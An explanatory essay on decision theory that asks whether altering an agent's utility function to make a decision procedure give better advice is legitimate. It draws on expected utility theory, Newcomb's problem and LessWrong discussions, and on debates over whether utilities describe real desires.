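# Can an agent's utility function be changed to make a decision procedure work?

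## What are a utility function and a decision procedure?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given what it believes and values. An agent is anything that can deliberate and act, usually a single person. The standard theory advises an agent to take the option with the best average result, judged by the agent's own values. Sometimes that advice looks foolish, and sometimes the calculation gives no answer. Some theorists then change the numbers that stand for the agent's values until the advice improves. Others object that those numbers describe the agent and should not be changed because a calculation came out badly.

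### Preferences, gambles and expected utility

An agent prefers one option to another when she judges it more desirable or more worthy of choice, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains. The options may be outcomes, which are ways things could turn out, or gambles (also called lotteries), which are lists of possible outcomes with a probability for each. The description of an outcome has to include everything about it that matters to the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) points out that a money outcome is therefore, strictly, the agent's total fortune and not just the prize.

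A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The expected utility of a gamble is the average of those numbers, weighted by probability. If a gamble gives outcomes x₁, x₂, … xₙ with probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ, then

EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ).

Suppose a cook making an omelette is deciding whether to add one more egg, which may be rotten. A large omelette has utility 10, a small one 6 and a ruined one 0. If the chance that the egg is rotten is one in ten, adding it has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, which is higher than the certain 6 from leaving it out. If the chance is one in two, adding it has an expected utility of only 5, so the cook should leave it out.

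The cook's ranking of the three omelettes does not by itself supply the 10 and the 6. Any three numbers in the right order would express the same ranking, so their averages are meaningless. The philosopher Frank Ramsey in 1926, and the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, got around this by using gambles to measure utility. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We offer her a choice between a sure trip to Bangkok and a gamble between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and vary the chance of Cardiff until she no longer minds which she gets. If that happens when the chance is three quarters, Bangkok's utility is 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

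### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In arriving at the traveller's 0.75, we already assumed that she values a gamble at its expected utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern identified four conditions, or axioms, that her preferences must meet for that assumption to hold.

- Completeness: for any two gambles, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes B at least as much as A, and C at least as much as B, then she likes C at least as much as A.
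- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, leaves her preference between them unchanged.

The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. An agent who would trade A for B, B for C, and then C plus a small fee for A ends up with A again but has lost the fee. Continuity implies that a person would accept some tiny risk of death for $10. People do take such risks, for example when they cross a road to pick up a dropped banknote, even though the implication can look absurd.

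Independence has drawn the most criticism. *Why you must maximize expected utility*, an essay from the online forum LessWrong, defends it with a bet on a coin. A correct call of heads pays $10,000, a correct call of tails pays $100, and a wrong call pays $1. There is also a 3% chance that the organiser will cancel the game. Anyone who would call heads if the game were certain to go ahead should surely still call heads, because cancellation is equally likely and has the same result whichever side they call.

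The theorem states that an agent's preferences over gambles satisfy these axioms if and only if some utility function exists for which she always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Results of this type are called representation theorems. (There is a technical assumption in the background, that a gamble whose prizes are themselves gambles is worth the same as the simple gamble it boils down to.)

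The traveller's case shows roughly why the theorem holds. Continuity guarantees that every outcome is equivalent to some mixture of the best and worst outcomes, as Bangkok is equivalent to a 75% chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam. If she is offered a coin flip between Bangkok and Amsterdam, Independence lets her replace Bangkok with its equivalent mixture without changing how she values the gamble. She then has a 37.5% chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam. Any gamble over the three cities reduces in this way to a chance of Cardiff, and she prefers a higher chance. That chance equals the gamble's expected utility, which here is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.375.

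The theorem has two limits. First, it takes probabilities as given, but most people facing a real choice must supply their own. The statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that a richer set of axioms yields both a utility function and a probability function from preferences alone. Second, the theorem shows that a suitable utility function exists, but not whether its numbers measure something real in the agent, such as strength of desire, or only summarise her preferences.

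### When are two utility functions the same?

The utility function in the theorem is not unique. If u represents an agent's preferences, so does au + b for any constants a and b, provided a is above zero. This is a positive affine transformation, like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit by multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32. Such a transformation cannot affect any choice. The probabilities in a gamble sum to one, so every expected utility EU becomes a × EU + b, and the options stay in the same order.

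Squaring the traveller's utilities, by contrast, is a curved transformation. It keeps the three cities in the same order but moves Bangkok down relative to the other two. The table compares a sure trip to Bangkok with a gamble that gives Cardiff with probability 0.7 and Amsterdam with probability 0.3.

| | u | 4u + 1 | u² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Bangkok | 0.75 | 4 | 0.5625 |
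| Cardiff | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Expected utility of the gamble | 0.7 | 3.8 | 0.7 |
| Better option | Bangkok | Bangkok | the gamble |

So the size of a utility has no meaning on its own, and neither does its sign, because adding a large enough b makes any negative utility positive. Every affine change preserves the ratios between differences in utility. For example, Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's in both of the first two columns. A change to a utility function matters only if it changes those ratios. An agent with different ratios has different preferences over at least some gambles, even if she still ranks every sure outcome as before.

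### The parts of a decision procedure

A decision procedure is a method that takes an agent's beliefs and values and returns a choice. The utility function is one of its inputs. The procedure itself must specify how to score a gamble, which probabilities to use when the agent supposes that she performs an act, and how choices made at different times should fit together.

The evaluation rule is the part that scores gambles. Expected utility scores a gamble by its mean, but other rules score it differently, such as by its median.

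The choice of probabilities is less obvious, because an act can be evidence of things it does not cause. The standard illustration is Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A predictor with a record of 99% accuracy has already filled the opaque box if she foresaw that the agent would take it alone, and has otherwise left it empty. Three theories disagree about how to reason in cases like this:

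- Under causal decision theory, an agent judges each option by what it causes; the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* contrasts this with a dependence that is merely evidential.
- Under functional decision theory, an agent chooses as if fixing the output of her decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure.
- Under updateless decision theory, an agent follows the policy that looked best before she made her observations, a policy being a complete plan that assigns an action to each possible observation.

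If each dollar counts as one unit of utility, the causal theorist reasons that the opaque box is full with some probability q that the choice cannot change. Taking one box is then worth q × 1,000,000, and taking both is worth 1,000 more, whatever q is. The functional theorist lets the prediction vary with the decision, so taking one box is worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 and taking both is worth 0.01 × 1,000,000 + 1,000 = 11,000. Both theorists assign the same utility to every outcome and maximize expected utility, but they use different probabilities to calculate it. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) makes the same point by quoting the philosopher James Joyce, who says that rival decision theories "should not be seen as offering competing theories of value".

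An agent's choices may not fit together over time if she learns something between making a plan and carrying it out. Wei Dai, who first described updateless decision theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), worked through a case known as counterfactual mugging. An agent has $100, and someone flips a fair coin. On heads, a predictor asks her for the $100. On tails, he gives her $10,000, but only if he predicts that she would have paid on heads. If the predictor is perfectly reliable, a policy of paying leaves her with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050. A policy of refusing leaves her with $100 either way, so before the flip, paying is much the better plan. Once the coin has landed heads, paying just costs her $100, and an agent who acts on her current beliefs refuses, even though she values money the same as before. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*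 counts this reversal as the fault that the updateless view is meant to fix. Dai called his own use of expected utility a "temporary placeholder", which suggests how far the evaluation rule can be separated from the rest of a procedure.

### Map and territory

The dispute over altering utility functions draws on the distinction between a map and its territory, which comes from Alfred Korzybski, a Polish engineer who founded a school of thought about language called General Semantics. In a lecture to the American Mathematical Society in December 1931, and again in his book *Science and Sanity* (1933), he gave the example of three cities that lie from west to east in the order Paris, Dresden, Warsaw. A map that puts Dresden first and Paris in the middle will mislead travellers. Korzybski concluded that "a map is not the territory it represents", but he added that a correct map is useful because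 its structure is similar to the territory's. Later popularisers mostly left out the point about structure. *Maps, Territory, and Self-Reflexivity*, an essay on the history of the phrase, traces this omission to S. I. Hayakawa's popular account of 1939.

A forecast of a 30% chance of rain describes the weather, so a forecaster who learns that she was wrong should revise it. A decision table also describes a situation, and its author has some freedom in how she does so. She can leave out the colour of the umbrella, but writing "dry" in a column won't make the afternoon dry. It is less clear how much freedom she has with the utilities, which are also numbers in the table but are supposed to record what somebody wants.

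### Where bad advice might come from

A travel agent now offers the traveller a gamble with an 80% chance of Cardiff and a 20% chance of Amsterdam in place of the sure trip to Bangkok. The gamble's expected utility is 0.8 and Bangkok's is 0.75, so her procedure recommends the gamble. She thinks this is plainly bad advice.

Her beliefs might be at fault. If the travel agent exaggerated and the true chance of Cardiff is 60%, the gamble is worth only 0.6 and Bangkok wins. Or the trouble might lie in the numbers for her values: put Bangkok at 0.9 instead of 0.75, and Bangkok wins again. She could also blame the procedure. A more cautious evaluation rule, one that scores a gamble by its worst outcome, gives the gamble 0 and again favours Bangkok. (In other problems the fault might lie in how the procedure supposes an act, or in how it ties a later choice to an earlier plan.)

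All three repairs make the procedure give the advice she wanted, so getting that advice is no evidence that a repair has corrected the fault. She can check her beliefs by asking how many of the travel agent's customers actually got to Cardiff. Her utilities are harder to check. The table would show the same 0.9 for Bangkok whether she had raised it because she realised that 0.75 never reflected how much she wanted to go there, or only because 0.9 makes the procedure recommend Bangkok.

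## Why object to changing the utility function?

When a procedure gives bad advice, some writers think the utility function is the first thing to change. A commenter on LessWrong argued for this in a discussion of tiny chances of enormous payoffs. Suppose a stranger asks for $100 and promises to save a quadrillion lives in return, and there is one chance in a trillion that he can do it. If every life counts equally, his offer is worth 1,000 lives on average, so an agent who maximizes expected utility should pay. The commenter proposed a ceiling on utility. If nothing can be worth more than a million lives, the offer is worth only a millionth of a life, and the agent can refuse. The commenter preferred to change the utility function because our utility functions are already very complicated and poorly understood, while the rules of reasoning and evidence are simpler and rest on mathematics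 instead of psychology.

Houshalter, another LessWrong member, considered the same remedy in *Against Expected Utility*. Houshalter called probabilities "sacred", because an event should have the same probability whatever the agent's goals, and because others could exploit an agent with inaccurate beliefs by offering her bets. But the utility function is "inherently subjective, with the goal of just producing the behavior we want". (Houshalter still rejected ceilings, since they make an agent indifferent to large rewards even when the rewards are likely, and blamed expected utility itself.) Yet Houshalter also allows that a person's "true utility function" might have a ceiling, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier view, because if the numbers exist only to produce the behaviour we want, there is no true set for them to match.

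The commenter's argument is better than it may look, because when two assumptions together lead to an absurd result, it is reasonable to suspect the less well-supported one first. But our ignorance of what somebody values only makes it likely that the numbers in their utility function are wrong, not that the convenient numbers are right.

### The argument

The objection to changing the utility function has three steps.

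1. A decision procedure should serve the values an agent already has, so we judge it by how well its advice serves them.
2. The utility function records those values. If we put different values into it, we change the test that the procedure has to pass.
3. A procedure that passes the altered test has therefore served the new values. This tells us nothing about whether it served the old ones, which was the original problem.

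Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* gives an extreme example. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and nearly always leaves with $1,000, while people who take one box nearly always leave with $1,000,000. Suppose she responds by changing her utility function, so that leaving with exactly $1,000 has a utility of 1 and every other result has a utility of 0. Taking both boxes still has the higher expected utility, and if the predictor is right 99% of the time, she now gets the best possible result 99% of the time. Yet nobody would conclude from this that causal decision theory handles Newcomb's problem well.

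The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz points out that any behaviour fits expected utility theory, since we can imagine an agent whose only goal is to behave in just that way. He does not consider this a defect, since he thinks the theory makes no predictions until we add an account of what the agent ultimately cares about. But an analyst who can choose the utilities freely can make expected utility agree with any verdict, so such agreement is no evidence for the procedure.

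The first step leaves open what it means to serve an agent's values well. Yudkowsky quotes a dialogue by James Joyce in which Rachel has taken the $1,000 in a version of Newcomb's problem and Irene, who refused it, is rich. When Irene asks why Rachel isn't rich too, Rachel replies that the psychologist had predicted her choice, so the million was never in her account and $1,000 was the most she could get. She may wish she had faced Irene's options, but she still thinks she chose correctly from her own. Yudkowsky answers that the predictor rewards a choice however the agent arrives at it, and that a rational agent should never envy someone else's mere choice. The two sides disagree about how to score a procedure, but neither proposes to settle the disagreement by changing how much Rachel wants the money.

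### Where the saying comes from

The idea that reasoning helps people pursue their values but does not determine them is much older than decision theory. David Hume argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that someone who would rather see the world destroyed than have a finger scratched makes no error of reasoning. He thought a desire could be unreasonable only if it rested on a false belief, such as the belief that the desired thing exists, or if the person chose means that would not achieve it. This view largely carries over to expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, or how to choose good means to one's ends.

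Philosophers who follow Aristotle instead hold that a rational choice has to aim at what is actually good, so they would reject the first step as it stands. They could tell an agent with bad values to change them, but their reason would be that the values are bad, not that a formula gave an awkward answer.

In his essay, Yudkowsky writes "The utility function is not up for grabs" in reply to the philosopher Vann McGee. McGee had argued that an agent must have a bounded utility function or be open to a Dutch book, a set of bets (an infinite series, in his version) that she would accept one by one but that together guarantee a loss. Yudkowsky replied that he loves life without any upper limit. He objected to being told first that he must follow a certain method of calculation, and then that he must change what he values so that the method won't lose. He advised, "Toss out the losing ritual;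 don't change the definition of winning."

By October 2009 the saying had its own page on the site's wiki, LessWrong's *The utility function is not up for grabs*. According to the page, decision theory can help an agent to win, but it does not settle what counts as winning. An editor complained that the page linked to no posts, so it was either a stub or original research. Zack Davis, who had created the page, added a link and said that the idea belonged with the site's other sayings about how rational agents should win, but deserved its own page.

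The page also lists exceptions. Zack Davis at first allowed reason to overrule a want only if the want was logically contradictory and so "couldn't exist anyway". Vladimir Nesov broadened this to cover people who are wrong about what they want, explaining in his edit note that a belief about one's goals can make perfect sense and still not match them.

The three steps above combine Yudkowsky's complaint about McGee, the wiki page, and a later remark by Nesov. None of these writers set out the whole argument or used the words "map" and "territory" to make the point. Other LessWrong commenters did describe utility functions as maps, but they were warning that any utility function we can write down is a crude model of what a person wants.

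### Are utilities like prior probabilities?

In January 2012, LessWrong member DanielLC wrote on the discussion page that the saying had things backwards. A prior probability is what an agent believes before seeing some evidence, and a posterior probability is what she should believe afterwards. DanielLC argued that the posterior follows from the prior, so the agent has no choice about it, but she can have whatever utility function she likes. Nesov answered the next day that a utility function is like a prior: "it's not something you can change, it's part of the problem statement".

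DanielLC and Nesov were partly talking about different things. DanielLC meant that no rule of reasoning dictates which utility function to have, and the wiki page agrees. Nesov meant that whoever works on a decision problem must take the agent's utility function as given. Both can be true, just as a tailor must take a customer's height as given even though no rule of reasoning dictates it.

A medical test shows why the comparison with priors helps the objection. A patient has a 1% chance of a disease before the test. The test comes out positive for 90% of people who have the disease and 9% of people who don't. After a positive result the chance that he is ill is

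0.01 × 0.9 / (0.01 × 0.9 + 0.99 × 0.09) ≈ 9%.

If he dislikes this answer, he can start again from a prior of 0.1% and get about 1%. The arithmetic is still correct, but he learns nothing about his health, because he chose the new prior to get the answer he wanted. An agent who picks her utilities to get the advice she wanted is in much the same position.

Jesse Clifton and a co-author explain why Houshalter could not simply reply that probabilities are special because a person with bad ones loses money. Arguments from sure loss, such as Dutch book arguments, show only that an agent risks a sure loss if her behaviour fits no combination of a prior and a utility function. They don't determine which prior or utility function she must have. A patient who stuck to a prior of 0.1% in all his bets would be consistent, and so would one who stuck to 1%.

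Priors still differ from utilities in an important way, because evidence gradually makes up for a poor choice of prior, as long as the prior wasn't zero. Suppose the patient takes the test five times, the errors are independent, and every result is positive. He should now be about 99.9% sure that he is ill if he started from 1%, and about 99% sure if he started from 0.1%. Evidence doesn't make utilities converge in this way. The traveller can learn more about Bangkok, but that changes her beliefs about what a trip there would be like. No series of observations about the world would lead her and someone with different tastes to assign the trip the same utility. So Nesov's comparison supports treating utilities as given in a particular problem, but it does not show that there is a correct value for them to match.

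### Four kinds of change

"Changing the utility function" can mean at least four things, and the objection applies more to some than to others. Suppose a commuter can drive to work or take the train. The drive takes 20 minutes, except on one day in five, when a traffic jam makes it an hour. The train always takes 35 minutes. She assigns a utility of 10 to the quick drive, 0 to the jam and 7 to the train. Driving has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, so her procedure recommends the car.

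The agent might only rescale her utilities, for example by multiplying them all by ten. That is a positive affine transformation, so the advice stays the same and the objection does not apply.

Or she might correct a wrong description of what she values. She realises she scored the options by time alone and forgot how much she enjoys reading on the train. On reflection, she would give up the train only for at least a nine-in-ten chance of a clear road. The train's utility is therefore 9, and the procedure should recommend it. The objection doesn't apply here either, since the new number more accurately describes what she wanted all along.

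Suppose instead that 7 was right, and that she would happily swap the train for anything better than a seven-in-ten chance of a clear road. A colleague tells her that any sensible procedure would recommend the train, so she replaces her own value with 9. The procedure now recommends the train, but if she follows its advice, she gets something worth 7 to her when she could have had something worth 8. The objection is aimed at this case, because the calculation shows how well the procedure serves a commuter who values the train at 9, not how well it serves her.

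Finally, she might change her own preferences. She saves her favourite detective novels for the train, and after a few months she likes the journey so much that 9 has become the right number. The procedure's recommendations are now good for her, but her new contentment is no evidence that they were good before she changed. Whether she had good reason to change is a separate question.

She enters 9 in each of the last three cases, and we can't tell from the number why she entered it, just as we can't with the traveller's 0.9 for Bangkok. Similarly, the LessWrong commenter's ceiling is a correction if the agent actually cares less and less about additional lives, but a substitution if she adopts it only to turn the stranger down.

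### Mistaken and inconsistent wants

According to the wiki page, we can use reason to overrule what somebody thinks she wants only when she is mistaken about it or when her wants are inconsistent. Both exceptions are hard to deny, and people who want to change a utility function can appeal to either.

One LessWrong reader asked how Yudkowsky could say that utility functions are not up for grabs and also think that moral arguments should sometimes persuade us. Another replied that we can learn about a thing without changing it. Mathematicians didn't change the set of prime numbers when they proved it was infinite. Similarly, a good argument might show a person what she already valued.

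Yudkowsky's own example shows how easily such a mistake can happen. He said that, for any finite N, he would turn down an 80.0001% chance of living N years in favour of an 80% chance of living forever plus a 0.0001% chance of living a googolplex years (an enormous but finite number). He concluded that his utility function must be unbounded. A reader pointed out that this does not follow. Suppose that living a googolplex years has utility 99, that the utility of longer finite lives approaches 100 without reaching it, and that living forever has utility 101. The first gamble is then always worth less than 0.800001 × 100 = 80.0001, while the second is worth slightly more than 0.8 × 101 = 80.8. He would therefore make the choices he described even though his utility function never goes above 101.

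He might still have an unbounded utility function, but those choices don't prove it. A defender of ceilings can therefore claim to be correcting his description of himself, while he can accuse the defender of substituting other values. A ceiling makes expected utility behave better, but that doesn't settle the matter. Another LessWrong commenter accepted that an absurd conclusion is some reason to revise the preferences that led to it. But the conclusion usually depends on the decision procedure as well, so we can't tell from its absurdity alone which of the two to revise. We would need more evidence about what he wants, like the evidence the commuter got by asking what chance of a clear road would tempt her off the train.

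Inconsistent wants raise a different problem, because something has to change and it may be unclear what. In Yudkowsky's *The Lifespan Dilemma*, an agent has an 80% chance of living 10^(10^10) years and will otherwise die within the hour. A trader offers, for a penny, to raise the possible lifespan from L years to 10^L years while multiplying her chance of getting it by 0.999999. Her chance of survival falls only to 79.99992%, so she accepts. The trader keeps repeating the offer, now for free, and she keeps accepting. After roughly 2.3 billion trades, her chance of surviving the hour is 1 in 10^1000. The trader offers to restore her original gamble for another penny, and she gladly pays, which leaves her where she began but two pennies poorer.

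The agent's preferences are circular, so by the wiki page's standard she may revise them. She could do so either by refusing one of the trades or by learning to be content with the tiny chance at the end. Yudkowsky admitted that the dilemma confused him. One commenter advised arbitrarily refusing some step, because human motives don't add up to a consistent whole. If the choice of step really is arbitrary, the agent has picked new values that are convenient to reason with, rather than discovered what she wanted all along. That looks a lot like the substitution the objection is meant to rule out.

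McGee could say that unbounded wants are inconsistent because they lead to a Dutch book, and that the exception for inconsistent wants therefore allows us to change them. Yudkowsky answers that the losses come from combining those wants with a particular procedure. If another procedure could serve the same wants without the losses, there would be nothing wrong with the wants. So to decide whether the exception applies, we must first decide how much to trust the procedure, which was the point in dispute.

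At least one desire is awkward for both exceptions. In *A desire that thwarts decision theory*, Schwarz considers someone whose only basic desire is to avoid maximizing expected utility, and who knows this for certain. Suppose she has two options and the first has higher expected utility. Choosing the second would then fulfil her desire, so the second would have higher expected utility, which is a contradiction. So the options must have equal expected utility, and she maximizes it whichever she chooses. This is a rough version of the argument, and Schwarz warns that the full one is not trivial. She isn't mistaken about what she wants. Davis's original exception covered only desires that could not exist, and hers apparently can, even though nothing she does will fulfil it. A theorist who rules it out because it causes trouble for expected utility is changing the agent's values to make the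 procedure work.

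## Is a utility function part of the territory?

The objection to changing the utility function assumes that an agent has values before anyone writes them down, and that the utility function records them. Many people who work with utility functions would deny this. Some regard utilities as a summary of an agent's choices, and others doubt that anyone's preferences are consistent enough for a utility function to represent. If they are right, an agent who changes its utility function may not be misreporting anything.

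### The world, the preferences and the function

The traveller has preferences about three cities, which we described with the numbers 0, 0.75 and 1. The cities, the preferences and the numbers can change separately. The world changes if Bangkok's airport closes, and her preferences change if she falls in love with someone who lives in Bangkok. If we replace the old numbers with 1, 4 and 5, only our description changes.

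Peter de Blanc argues in *The Domain of Your Utility Function* that a person's calculation happens in her mind but does not have to be about her mind. She can imagine several futures and score them by how many people are alive in each, or by how many of those people have ice cream. He is answering a familiar argument for selfishness, which comes from confusing the world with the preferences. The argument claims that because a person's decisions depend only on what is in her mind, she can only compare future states of her own mind. Someone who dies to save others must then expect enough satisfaction in her last moments to outweigh the rest of her life.

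One of his readers proposed a thought experiment in which your best friend is dying and you must choose between two pills. One would cure him but leave you convinced for life that he had died. The other would let him die but leave you convinced that he was well and living on another planet. Most people would presumably choose the cure. Their preference is a fact about them, but it concerns their friend's health, not their own beliefs about it.

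The opposite mistake is to confuse the preferences with the function. A commenter on *Against utility functions*, a LessWrong post by Qiaochu, wrote that "Utility functions belong to the math, not the territory." The commenter compared them to the mathematics we use for a gold coin. Ballistics predicts the coin's path best in some cases and economics does in others, and we find out which to use by experiment. That seems right, but it is true of every mathematical description. Degrees Celsius belong to the mathematics too, yet they describe a real property of water. The remark leaves open whether the numbers in a utility function describe anything in the agent, and if so what.

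### Utilities as strengths of desire

Realists about utility think the numbers measure something psychological, such as how strongly the agent wants each outcome. Utility theory began with roughly this view. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed that people should maximize expected satisfaction instead of expected money, and that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of total wealth. Going from $1,000 to $2,000 would then add as much satisfaction as going from $10,000 to $20,000. Lara Buchak points out in her *Oxford Handbook* chapter *Decision Theory* that Bernoulli assumed everyone should use the same utility function.

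According to Wedgwood's *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, modern realists hold that the strength of a preference is a real fact about a person's state of mind, which her ranking of the options may reveal but does not constitute. So a realist can say that somebody acted against her own utility function. This fits how we ordinarily talk about a dieter who gives in to temptation. If utilities were whatever drives choice, we would have to say that the dieter wanted the cake most, all things considered, and made no mistake.

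Meacham and Weisberg's *Rejecting Representationalism* uses the dieter to make this point and adds a case about shopping. Many people will drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. We could say these shoppers have a special love of bargains, but if utility includes every habit and impulse that affects behaviour, there is little point in telling people to maximize it.

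Realism has another advantage. The proofs of the representation theorems assume that the agent has preferences over an infinite range of prospects, which nobody has. Wedgwood notes that this need not trouble a realist, because strengths of desire might be measurable even when the theorems can't be used to prove that they are. The weakness of realism is that people don't seem able to discover their precise utilities by introspection. If the traveller wants Bangkok to degree 0.75, she found this out by thinking about gambles.

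### Utilities as a record of preferences

When Houshalter attacked expected utility, one reader replied that a utility function is by definition the thing whose expectation a rational agent maximizes. On this view, it just encodes what the agent would do in hypothetical situations. Another added that the function in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is not the same as one reached another way, such as by declaring that every life counts equally. Houshalter complained that they were arguing by definition.

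Buchak calls the view that preferences define utility "constructivism". One argument for it is that we can observe choices, or at least ask about them, and use the theorem to get utilities from them without assuming anything about what goes on inside the agent. A constructivist can also hold that utility refers to nothing psychological, which Buchak calls "formalism", but doesn't have to. Functionalists, for example, think that wanting something is a real mental state that consists at least partly in its role in a person's preferences.

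Functionalists can also allow for lapses. Buchak imagines a woman who generally carries an umbrella when the forecast gives at least a 50% chance of rain, but once leaves it at home when rain is almost certain. We would use her usual behaviour to judge how much she minds carrying it, and treat the exception as a failure to act on what she wants.

If utilities only encode preferences, Yudkowsky cannot keep his unlimited love of life and throw out the "losing ritual" of expected utility, as he wanted to, because the ritual defines his utility function. He would need some other sense in which his love of life has no limit. The LessWrong commenter who proposed a ceiling is in a better position, because an agent who would always have turned down the stranger's offer never had a utility function that counts every life equally.

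### Do people have a utility function at all?

Meacham and Weisberg review extensive evidence that people's preferences violate the axioms. In the early 1970s the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people often choose a bet with a high chance of a small prize over one with a low chance of a large prize, yet ask a higher price to sell the second bet. This suggests that their preferences are not transitive. In other experiments people picked a gamble even though another offered at least as good a chance of winning a prize of any given size or larger. Psychologists have largely turned to other theories to explain such choices, although expected utility still has some defenders as a description of behaviour.

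Many preferences may not exist until somebody asks about them. The traveller may never have compared a sure trip to Bangkok with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff. If her answer depends on how we phrase the question, we may have created the 0.75 by asking.

Qiaochu's practical concern was that people who think they know their utility function may do bizarre things because of what it implies, and that if they are wrong about it, being consistent makes matters worse. Inconsistency, Qiaochu argued, "can be a hedge against making extremely bad decisions". Other members replied that a utility function is still something to aim for. One critic compared this to telling a person who has never done a backflip to try one.

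A person can change his mind and still have stable preferences. The commenters discussed a man who wants a relationship when he is single and wants to be single when he is in one. One suggested that he always wants both intimacy and freedom but notices only the one he lacks, just as a man complains about whichever foot you are standing on. Another asked how we could tell this apart from a harmless taste for variety, like wanting to sleep at night and be awake during the day. The first replied that we could talk to him and see whether he is comfortable with the pattern. That test is reasonable, but it relies on evidence beyond his choices.

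### Deciding what to value

An agent might also have to decide some of her values herself. Carlsmith raises this possibility in an essay on ethics, where he asks what moral philosophers could be doing if there is no objective moral truth. Some answer that the truth is whatever they would believe after enough reflection. He objects that such an inquiry could lead anywhere, even to maximizing bricks, and would still count as correct. He calls this "map-making with no territory". His best guess is that ethics is an especially general form of deciding what to do.

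Carlsmith gives an example of three claims that each sound plausible but can't all be true: it is wrong to let a nearby child drown to avoid ruining an expensive suit, it is permissible to buy such a suit instead of donating the money to save a distant child, and there is no morally significant difference between the two cases. Someone who believes in moral facts will conclude that at least one claim is false. Someone who doesn't could decide which to give up, or could ignore the inconsistency and keep all three. Carlsmith wants to reject this last option, but he is dissatisfied with two popular reasons for rejecting it. One is that we simply happen to like consistency, and the other is that inconsistent people are open to money pumps.

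Someone can deny that there are moral facts and still accept that there are facts about what people want. Hume thought reason could not condemn a desire, but he never doubted that people have desires. So Carlsmith's picture matters for utility functions mainly where the psychological facts don't settle what someone prefers. Suppose the traveller examines herself as carefully as she can and finds no answer about how Bangkok compares with gambles between the other cities. She can still make up her mind, and the resulting 0.75 will be her decision. The agent in the Lifespan Dilemma may have to do the same when she picks a trade to refuse.

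### What the representation theorem leaves open

Meacham and Weisberg argue that a representation theorem does not establish that a utility function is a real feature of an agent. The theorem guarantees only that some utility function matches the preferences of any agent who meets the axioms. A bank machine behaves like a tireless human teller, but nobody infers from this that there is a teller inside.

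They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximizes expected utility and then acquires Moriarty's beliefs and desires, while somehow keeping his old preferences between options. The theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, but these no longer describe what he believes or wants, and he no longer maximizes expected utility.

The philosopher Lyle Zynda gave a more exact example in 2000. He showed that the same preferences fit a different set of beliefs if we also change the rule that combines beliefs with utilities. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*, a draft paper that builds on his work, contains a version with these steps:

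1. Start with an agent who maximizes expected utility, using the probabilities p and utilities u.
2. Replace each probability with a degree of belief b = 9p + 1. An impossible event now gets 1 and a certain event gets 10. These are not probabilities on any scale, because the two sides of a fair coin get 5.5 each, which adds up to 11 and not 10.
3. Change the rule. For each possible outcome, multiply its utility by b and then subtract the utility once. Add up the results.
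4. Since (9p + 1)u − u = 9pu, each option's score is exactly nine times its expected utility. The options therefore stay in the same order.

Suppose the traveller must choose between a sure trip to Bangkok and a gamble with a 0.7 chance of Cardiff and a 0.3 chance of Amsterdam. Bangkok now scores 10 × 0.75 − 0.75 = 6.75. Cardiff contributes 7.3 × 1 − 1 = 6.3 to the gamble and Amsterdam contributes nothing, so Bangkok still wins, as it did before by 0.75 to 0.7. We could not tell from any choice she made which calculation she had used.

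Zynda's example leaves the utilities alone, but we can change them in the same way. As we saw earlier, squaring the traveller's utilities makes the usual rule favour the gamble. If the rule averages the square roots of these new utilities, Bangkok again scores 0.75 and the gamble 0.7. This changes both her utility function and her evaluation rule, but none of her preferences.

The draft paper also describes a case in which the rule stays almost the same but the beliefs and utilities both change. This requires that the utility of an outcome can vary with the circumstances in which it happens. The table shows this case for the commuter who can drive or take the train.

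| | Description A | Description B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a clear road | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Probability of a jam | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Utility of driving on a clear road | 10 | 16 |
| Utility of driving in a jam | 0 | 0 |
| Utility of the train when the road is clear | 7 | 11.2 |
| Utility of the train when there is a jam | 7 | 2.8 |
| Expected utility of driving | 8 | 8 |
| Expected utility of the train | 7 | 7 |

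In description B we divided the probability of a clear road by 1.6 and multiplied every utility on a clear day by 1.6. We did the same for jams, using 0.4. The changes cancel out, so both descriptions give the same expected utility to every option she could face. Yet in description A she expects a clear road and likes the train equally on all days, while in description B she thinks a clear road and a jam are equally likely and cares four times as much about clear days. Savage's theorem picks out one description only because it assumes that the utility of an outcome never depends on the circumstances, and Meacham and Weisberg doubt that this is true of people.

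### Can we bridge the gap?

We can draw conclusions about an agent's mind from the theorem only with the further claim that the theorem's probabilities and utilities are really hers. Meacham and Weisberg argue that this claim is either unsupported or uninteresting.

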